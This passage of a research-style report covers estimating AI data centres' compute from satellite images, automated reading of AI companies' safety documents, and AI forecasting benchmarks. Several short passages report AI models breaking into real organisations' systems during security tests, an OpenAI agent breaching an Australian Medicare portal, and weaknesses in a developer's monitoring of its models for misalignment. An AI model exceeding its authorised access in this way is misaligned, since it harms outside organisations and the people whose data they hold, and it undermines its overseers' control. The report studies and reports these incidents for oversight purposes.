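The two overheads cover everything else that draws power alongside the AI chips. For a recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI estimates that a server uses 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips alone, and that networking and other equipment adds a further 14%. The last step is to express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance:

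H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

A site's computing power in H100-equivalents is the number of 8-bit operations its chips can do per second, divided by the number one Nvidia H100 can do. For example, Globaia (2026), a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a site in Dalton, Georgia, belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave, as having 28 megawatts of IT power and using Nvidia B300 chips. Each B300 needs about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the overheads, so the site has enough power for 12,750 of them. Each does about 5 quadrillion operations a second, 2.53 times as many as an H100, so the site has about 32,200 H100-equivalents.

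Cost is simpler to estimate. Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and the rest for construction. At that rate, Omaha's three buildings, which total 237 megawatts, cost $9 billion.

The weak point in this chain is the chip type, which Epoch AI usually has to guess from the owner's recent purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. Omaha's three buildings have the same power, but by Epoch AI's estimates the first added 40,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and the third added 111,000 in 2026, because Google's chips had improved. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 169 megawatts of IT power, six times as much as Dalton, yet Globaia lists it as having slightly less compute than Dalton, about 31,900 H100-equivalents. This estimate assumes that Alibaba uses the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia designed to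 comply with American export controls. If the buildings secretly held B300s, the same power would support about 195,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images would not show the difference.

### How far off the estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it compared the model's predictions with another figure, such as an estimate from the number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference cases.

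A further analysis suggests that 80% of the database's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 100 megawatts, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140 megawatts. The estimates can roughly rank the largest sites, but they are far too imprecise to enforce a limit that a developer might exceed by 10%.

The worst published mistake came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. An error that inflated a site's estimate by half would be much harder to notice than one that gave such an implausible result.

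The best protection against error is to have several sources. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some sites provide much less evidence. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans on the outside, so the cooling model can't estimate their power.

Predicting a site's future capacity is harder than measuring its current capacity. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the Colossus 2 site in Memphis to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Late in the year Epoch AI put it at 1.1 million, which still made it the largest site in the database by compute. Epoch AI had also expected a Microsoft site near Atlanta to reach roughly 1 gigawatt of total facility power by March. Its later estimate was 636 megawatts of IT power, which falls short of a gigawatt even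 with a generous allowance for overhead. An Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses did pass a gigawatt, as predicted. These comparisons check Epoch AI's forecasts against its own later estimates, not against meter readings.

### How much of the world's compute is in the database

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the exact world total.

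Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 15% in a paper from the same year. This figure appears to date from the launch of the database, which was then much smaller. Its 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered. The 15% is a share of chips delivered, including some not yet installed, whereas the newer figure is a share of capacity in use. Koopmanschap and Barten also apply the 15% to a count of 20.2 million chips, although Epoch AI was measuring compute, and one new chip can have as much compute as several old ones. The rise from 15% to 46% mostly reflects the sites Epoch AI added in a year, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

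The world total comes from a separate top-down project, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It starts with chipmakers' reported revenue, adds analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases, and divides the chips among their likely buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. Of the remainder, about 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% of the compute at the end of 2025, and its *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022 to Google alone.

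Sales records account for far more chips than satellite images do, although they don't reveal where the chips are. They are also weakest on China, where a government would most want the information. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to China as a whole rather than to the companies that hold them, and its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips.

### Checking announcements against images

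A watchdog may be able to check whether a company's announcement is true without counting chips. The Federation of American Scientists tried this in a study of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The study's author had previously worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent test of the approach.

On 15 October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre. A free satellite image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier, on 3 April, shows unfinished foundations. The builders could have done a lot in that time, so later images are better evidence. Images from May and June show workers still laying what look like concrete slabs, and the metal framework was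 only nearing completion in August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

Khazna had also originally said that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to build, and the images suggested that this one would not be ready by then. In April 2025 the company itself gave a new date of December 2026 for the first phase, so observers could have learned much the same thing without the images.

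The second case was Colossus 1 in Memphis, where the aerial photographs of April 2025 had contradicted the official account of the gas turbines. The Federation used images of the site mainly to practise identifying equipment. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 megawatts. The Federation saw a second substation of about the same size, inferred that it would supply the same amount, and found that the utility had announced an additional 150 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was less precise, with a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts around a published figure of 300.

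An image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, fewer than the 15 the county had permitted by then. The Federation took this as proof that xAI was keeping to the limit. The image is good evidence of how many turbines were on the site that day, but it can't show how much they were polluting.

### Measuring exhaust from orbit

Another kind of satellite instrument can measure the gases emitted by a data centre's power plant. Colossus 2 draws its power from a gas plant about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. The owner, called SpaceXAI since SpaceX acquired xAI, had 69 temporary turbines there by August 2026. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) measured the plant's output of nitrogen oxides, toxic gases that turbines produce. The study used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the United States every hour in patches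 of about 2 by 4.5 kilometres.

They first compared April to July 2025, before the turbines started, with the same months of 2026. Average nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometres of the plant had risen by 50%. The wind was about 15% weaker in 2026, too little to explain the rise, and monitors at an older power station nearby showed it was emitting very little.

To estimate the turbines' emissions, the researchers rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged the images over two weeks at a time. This lines up plumes too faint to see in a single pass. They then subtracted the pollution from before the turbines arrived and calculated how much gas was drifting downwind each hour. They tested the method on seven power plants whose own monitors record their emissions. The method underestimated those emissions by a factor of 1.78, so they multiplied their estimates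 for Colossus 2 by the same factor.

From March to mid-August 2026 the plant emitted an average of 870 kilograms an hour, give or take 165. That is about 19 times the roughly 47 kilograms an hour its permit implied, with a 95% interval of 11 to 26 times. Without the calibration correction, the estimate would still have been about ten times the expected level.

The measurement shows how much dirtier the actual plant was than the one regulators had approved. The permit was for 41 permanent turbines with equipment to remove nitrogen oxides. Construction was late, so the company kept using temporary ones, and in late July only 14 of the 69 turbines had that equipment. Whether running the plant that way was illegal is a question for the courts, where the NAACP filed a lawsuit over the turbines.

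TEMPO could not have detected emissions at the permitted level, so the method can expose a gross excess but can't confirm that a plant is complying. Unlike photographs, emissions data can also hint at how much the turbines are being used. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that the company was running only some of them at first. The method would give no such hint about a data centre on grid power.

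Heat may be a more general sign of activity. In New Jersey, drone photographs from March 2026 showed a 50-megawatt building with its rooftop cooling fully installed, and its reported start date was October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concluded from thermal images that it was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in the result, but the case is a reason not to assume that installed equipment is in use. The Federation recommends trying thermal imaging next, now that a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can detect heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

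### What stays out of sight

Small sites are the clearest gap. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how a data centre's appearance changes as it shrinks.

| Compute (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very, on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
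| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings have them |

They conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this threshold rests largely on Clymer's classifier and its small sample. An intelligence agency might do better. Deliberate concealment would make sites of every size harder to find.

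Electricity records would help only a little. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. Outsiders would also need the utility to share its records.

The amount of compute that fits below the threshold is growing. Epoch AI projects that Omaha's fifth building will add about 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 with the same 79 megawatts of power as the first. At that density, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 50,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had roughly twice that many in total at the end of 2023.

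Outsiders may also find a site and still not know who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and the arrangements for a particular building are often secret. Even at Omaha, Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user. Its estimates for whole companies are therefore rough. It estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range for SpaceXAI, which owned most of the chips it used, was narrower, at 551,000 to 700,000.

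Records are weaker in much of the world outside the United States. Some governments don't publish permits, and without them Epoch AI can say much less about what a company plans to build. The equipment can also look different, since substations in China are often indoors. Xie and colleagues found that 67% of the AI capacity they could identify in 2024 was in the United States, but some of that lead may reflect where documents are public.

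None of these methods shows whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors with meters inside the site might be able to tell, but they would need the owner's permission or a legal right to enter.

### What would settle how much outsiders can see

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute because, in the Federation's summary, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. Later results have mostly contradicted them on power, at least for large sites with visible cooling, but they still seem right about the chips. Epoch AI's chip counts come from sales data and assumptions about timing, and the Zhangbei example shows how inaccurate the counts could be if an assumption is wrong.

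Three tests would narrow the disagreement. The first is to check more estimates against the owners' own data. Epoch AI would publish its estimates for a random selection of sites, and the owners would then disclose the metered power and the number and type of chips. Companies now choose which sites to discuss, and those may be the easiest to estimate.

A blind search would test how well searchers can find sites that nobody has announced. They would get satellite images of a region but no news reports or permits, and their findings would be checked against a utility's complete list of its large customers. The results should include the false alarms and the share of sites found at each size. Repeating the test outside the United States would show how much Epoch AI's success depends on American paperwork.

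The last test, already under way, is whether the compute Epoch AI has located approaches the total that chipmakers have sold as Epoch adds more sites. If the located share keeps climbing toward 80% or 90%, outsiders can see most of the world's large-scale AI hardware without anyone's permission. If it stalls at 60% after a thorough search for every site above 10 megawatts, much of the compute is either in smaller sites or deliberately hidden.

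## Reading what AI companies publish

Outsiders learn what a company tested before it released a model, and what it promised to do if a test went badly, mostly from the company's own documents. There are now a great many of these. A leading developer typically publishes a safety framework and, for each major model, a system card. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, and its *Risk Report* for August 2026 is more than 80 pages long.

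The law requires some of this, including the safety frameworks that SB 53 covers in California. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that already apply or soon will. In the European Union, developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. In September 2026 six American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

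AI developers' safety disclosures are still patchy. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Developers had published agent-specific system cards for only four of the agents and disclosed no internal safety results for 25.

### How the software works

Software for reading these documents is usually a pipeline, a fixed series of steps in which a language model does most of the reading. A watchdog might use one to find out whether a developer tested if a new model could help someone make biological weapons.

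The software first searches the developer's website, code repositories and PDFs for relevant material. If this search misses the right document, no later step can correct the error.

Next it extracts the passages relevant to the question and keeps a link to each so a person can check them. Keyword search works badly because developers use different headings. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in 100 model cards, the short documents that describe a model. Information about how to use the model appeared under 97 of those names. A language model can recognise that two sections with different names cover the same subject.

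The software then scores the passages against a written criterion, and the score depends heavily on how the criterion is worded. For the same page, the answer can be yes to "Does the developer discuss biological risks?" and no to "Does the developer report its biological tests in enough detail for others to repeat them?"

To follow changes over time, the software repeats the process on each new version. Ordinary text comparison finds every altered word, and the language model then judges whether an alteration matters, for example when "we will pause" becomes "we will consider pausing". The model must also check whether a deleted promise has moved to another document.

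### Agents against human researchers

The best public test of such software comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, including the sources of their training data and their policy on whistleblowers.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Changes in the method account for part of this rise and fall, so the drop in 2025 doesn't show exactly how much the industry's openness declined. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which could include facts the companies had never published, and 14 companies submitted one. Only seven did in 2025, when the researchers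 also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

For six companies that submitted no report, the researchers searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 do the same search separately. The agent was restricted to the companies' own pages, but it could make up to ten web searches per indicator and read whole PDFs. For each indicator, it returned a score, linked evidence, a list of what was missing and a justification. The researchers then compared its evidence with their own.

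| Subject of the indicators | Humans found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, compute and other inputs (34) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model and its release (30) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use and effects after release (36) | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All 100 | 8 | 13 |

*Average number of indicators per company.*

Across the six companies, the agent found more than the humans on 78 of 600 indicators and less on 48. It did best on information about use and effects, which tends to be scattered over many web pages. Wan and colleagues think it did worse on training data because finding it means reading a few long documents closely. This is a little surprising, since patient reading of long documents is what people most often hope AI will do for them.

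The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and the researchers often needed expert knowledge to tell the difference. They checked every item by hand, and no AI system set any of the published scores. They counted what each side missed but not the agent's false leads, so their tally can't show how much of the agent's output a less expert user could trust. Current models are much stronger than Claude 4 and would probably miss less and produce fewer false leads, but they may still produce some.

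Human readers make mistakes too. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on 138 of them, about 11%. They then sent every company its draft scores. The companies corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average. Some of the increase came from new disclosures and some from corrections to the researchers' first reading. A pipeline that publishes its scores without asking the companies would miss those corrections.

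### Fifty models for three dollars

Mamirov and colleagues automated the reading entirely. Their pipeline searches the web for documents about a model and passes what it finds to three language models. For each item on a list, such as jailbreaks or training data, each model independently labels the documentation "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the pipeline takes the majority label. It then combines the results using fixed weights. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total, critical risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks 20%, and training data 15%.

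Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, which would pay for a few minutes of a researcher's time. A small charity could afford to rescore every model every week.

The results suggest that developers say least about the subjects that matter most for safety. Documenting deceptive behaviour was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They also lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

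Voting removes some kinds of error. If three models were each wrong on 10% of the items, independently of one another, two or more would be wrong on the same item only about 3% of the time. But all three models judge the same search results, so if the search misses a system card, they will all vote "absent", and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more certain. Mamirov and colleagues describe the pipeline as validated because it handled many types of model and document. That shows it runs on varied material, but only a comparison with careful human scores would show whether its answers are right.

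### Two verdicts on xAI

The two projects reached very different conclusions about xAI. Wan and colleagues' Index gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score, while Mamirov and colleagues' Atlas gave its documentation about 80%, among the best. Anthropic also got about 80% in the Atlas, but in the Index it scored about three times as much as xAI. A difference in strictness alone would not explain this, because a stricter method would lower every company's score and leave their order much the same.

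The criteria differ in weight and strictness, but the weights can't explain the gap. The Atlas puts 60% of its weight on training data, critical risks and safety evaluation. The Index found that xAI disclosed nothing that met the Index's standards on training data, risks or the safety measures built into the model. A company with no marks in those three Atlas categories could score at most 40% overall. To reach 80%, xAI must have earned at least 40 of those 60 points.

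The rest of the gap must come mainly from different documents or a lower scoring standard, and both probably contributed. The Index assessed Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for a later model, Grok 4.1, and describe them as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks, which come from knowledge that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. xAI had disclosed very little on these subjects for Grok 3, and they carry heavy weight in the Atlas. So xAI's documentation seems to have improved in the areas where it would gain the most points.

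The Index also had stricter criteria. To get the point for listing what its model could do, for example, a company had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. It got the point for evaluating risks only if it published the results when it released the model. The Atlas uses a looser test, whether the information is substantive and specific. Its web search may also have found other people's writing about Grok, whereas the Index accepted only the company's own publications. Nobody has scored both models under both sets of criteria, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

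Both projects measure how complete the documents are. A system card that reports a test in detail earns the marks even if the company ran the test badly or, in principle, never ran it. The Future of Life Institute's panel of experts, who graded safety practices as well as disclosure, gave xAI an F in July 2026. They found no procedure linking a breach of the company's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. A failing grade from the panel is compatible with a high score in the Atlas, because a company can document weak safety practices thoroughly.

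A complete document can also contain a weak argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Language models can also look for gaps in an argument, but this is harder than checking which topics a document covers, and neither the Index nor the Atlas attempted it.

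### Tracking changes in policy

A company that weakens a promise may not draw attention to it, so several groups track what companies have said. One is the Midas Project, the nonprofit watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates developers' safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Researcher Zach Stein-Perlman built two more trackers, AI Lab Watch and AISafetyClaims.org, which examine what companies do to prevent catastrophe and how they argue that their models are safe.

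When the Future of Life Institute listed Stein-Perlman's two sites in July 2026, neither had changed since September 2025. In those ten months Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and several companies released new generations of models. Trackers that depend on one expert's spare time go out of date, and AI could help a lot with this. Software can check a hundred web pages every night and save a dated copy of each, so the expert has to look only at the changes. Most of these will be trivial, and if the software flags too many of them, reviewing them will use up the time it was meant to save.

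People, however, produced the best-known recent finding about weakened promises. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, a third-party review, found that leading companies had retreated from their safety commitments, and news outlets reported this in July. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators, from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in their own areas of expertise, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades, and Anthropic came first with a C+.

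The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) said the companies had "quietly" backed away. That is not quite fair to Anthropic, which announced and explained its change.

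The finding about pauses is more solid than the grades, because anyone with the old and new versions can check it, while the grades depend on who sits on the panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the panellists share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. Some indicators also reward companies for answering the institute's survey or for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could decline to do either for reasons that have little to do with how carefully it tests its models.

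The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

### What the documents leave out

Some important facts are public but easy to overlook. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not run on conversations with the contractors who rate its models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew this from the report's fourth section and called it more serious than the headline finding, that Anthropic had raised its estimate of one kind of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low". An AI that can read whole reports without tiring would be a great help here, if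 someone asks it to look for alarming facts. A pipeline that only checks whether a report covers biological risk would count the passage in Anthropic's favour.

Other facts appear only in a document's internal version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the same August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version, which included examples withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

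The public version has an appendix on monitoring that covers how it works, how Anthropic tested it and what its limitations are. Anyone scoring the appendix for completeness would probably mark it "detailed", but the missing examples made experts think less of the monitoring. The review was fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove passages, though it removed none.

Anthropic did use that right on a later METR report about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders and any software they use can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

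Missing evidence can also make it impossible to tell whether a company has reached one of its own limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A policy tracker can show where a company has set such a threshold, but determining whether a model has passed it requires data from inside the company.

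Sometimes the company doesn't know the facts either. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. A pipeline that accurately extracted the count from the July announcement would therefore have recorded at least one incident too few. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

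A company may also publish nothing about an incident for some time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Between June and September, software could have read every page on OpenAI's website without finding out about the breach. The *AI Safety Index* gave OpenAI a C in July, based on evidence that ended before the breach could have become public. Such a delay is hard for outside readers to detect, because a company that hasn't reported an incident publishes the same thing as one that hasn't had any.

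### How to test the readers

Researchers could resolve the disagreement over xAI by scoring the documents for Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 under both sets of criteria and checking every answer by hand. If Grok 4.1 scored far higher than Grok 3 under both, that would show that xAI's documents had improved. If both models scored high under the Atlas's criteria and low under the Index's, the disagreement would come from the criteria. If the hand checks overturned many answers, it would come from software errors. At the Atlas's prices, the four automated runs would cost about 25 cents, though the checking might take several days.

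Policy trackers need a different test, one that uses edits whose meaning is already known. A tester could take real safety frameworks, weaken some promises by a word or two, move others unchanged to a new page, and fix a few typos. The tracker's score would be the share of weakened promises it found, reported with the number of harmless edits it flagged. Companies may start writing with machine readers in mind, so the test should also include promises made vague on purpose.

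Neither test would show whether the documents are true. To find that out, researchers would have to record what a pipeline concludes from a company's public documents and compare it with what auditors later find inside the company. METR's October review comes close to such a comparison, but it covers one company and one report. The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could supply many more cases if they publish their findings. If those findings mostly confirm what careful outside readers had concluded, public documents are a fair guide to a company's conduct. If the auditors usually form a worse opinion, as METR did of Anthropic's monitoring, outsiders should treat a verdict drawn from public documents as the best case.

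## Forecasting what developers and governments will do

Six American AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a good estimate of whether they will do so used to require a team of skilled forecasters, thousands of dollars and weeks of work. AI systems now produce such estimates quickly and cheaply, and do about as well as the human teams on ordinary questions.

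### From a worry to a number

Forethought wants to make getting a forecast as easy as a web search. It calls its design "ambient superforecasting", after superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. A user would type a question in everyday language. The system would propose several precise versions of it, forecast each one, and explain how they might differ from what the user meant. It could also warn the user when its record in that area was weak.

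The promise about auditors shows why the first step matters, because nobody can score a forecast about whether companies will "keep their word". A usable question about one of the six companies might be: "By the end of 31 December 2026, will the company have publicly named an outside organisation it has hired to audit its safety controls?" Under that wording, the answer is No for a company that has signed a contract without announcing it. Someone must also decide whether a nonprofit that only tests models is an auditor.

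Next, the system looks for a base rate in similar past cases to use as a starting point. Suppose it finds 20 safety promises with deadlines and AI developers kept 13 of them on time, a rate of 65%. The starting point depends on which promises the system counts as similar, since companies may take promises to a government more seriously than promises in a blog post.

The system then searches the news. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a set of simple bots that do this. After the search, the bots give a language model a prompt of about 30 lines, with instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each outcome could happen. The prompt also includes a reminder to lean toward the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The estimate would be lower if the company had named nobody with a few weeks to go, and higher if the search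 found a report that it was choosing between two firms.

Each Metaculus bot makes five forecasts and combines them. If five runs on the auditor question give 70%, 75%, 78%, 81% and 86%, the median is 78%.

The last step is calibration, which means correcting a forecast using the forecaster's record. If events that the system rated at about 78% have happened 80% of the time, it should report 80%. Some corrections are much larger. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined political scientists' forecasts of 69 events that would be bad for American democracy. On average the experts gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% of them happened. Little used that record to adjust later forecasts. This lowered the experts' median estimate of the chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian (its adviser on rules) by June 2025 from 50% to 14%.

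If each of the six companies had an independent 80% chance of naming an auditor, the chance that all six would do so would be 26%. The real chance is probably higher, because they all face the same political pressure.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast error is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that a company will name an auditor. The forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the company names one and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A single score is little evidence of skill, so testers average over many questions.

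Average scores can mislead when events are rare. Suppose a watchdog lists 100 possible abuses and five of them happen. A forecaster who gives each one a 5% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better), which looks excellent, but the forecast doesn't show which abuses are more likely. Another forecaster gives a 50% chance to ten of them, including the five that happen, and no chance to the rest. That forecaster has narrowed the watchdog's list to ten, yet scores 0.025, only 0.0225 better. In an earlier comparison, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101, a gap of similar size that the institute called "modest".

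### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute made that comparison on ForecastBench, a test it runs continuously. Half of the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them. It also ranked above their median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before.

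The humans in this comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering newer questions since. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but a two-year-old baseline is still a weakness. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

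ForecastBench also shows forecasters the platform's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, calculated how well someone would score by submitting that probability unchanged. They would get about 70.9 on the test's index, where 100 is perfect and always guessing 50% earns 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did reliably worse than the probability they were shown, and none did reliably better after a correction for multiple tests.

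ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 when they were given the market price for a question and 51.5, barely better than guessing, when they weren't. Most questions about a company's promises have no market price, so a watchdog's system would often have to forecast without one. However, the basic models lacked the tools that full forecasting systems have, and a system that can search should score higher than 51.5.

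Metaculus runs a fairer race, in which humans and bots answer the same new questions. In spring 2026 it entered 173 bots and put 99 of the questions to ten professional forecasters, or Pros, as well. It picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions and hid the Pros' forecasts from them. For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ Pros' probability for it)

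A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the scores for every season so far.

| Season | Average score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means that the bots gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pros did. At the summer score of −0.26, the figure is 99.7%, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. The best individual humans still have an edge. Pros took the top four places in the summer when Wilson ranked everyone separately, though in the spring they had taken nine of the top ten. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

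### Questions about governments

Some of the Metaculus questions concern conduct that a watchdog would monitor. In the spring, forecasters predicted whether the US government would be designating Anthropic a supply chain risk on 1 May (it was) and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Metaculus breaks its spring results down by question format, not topic, so they don't show whether the bots predicted politics as well as petrol prices.

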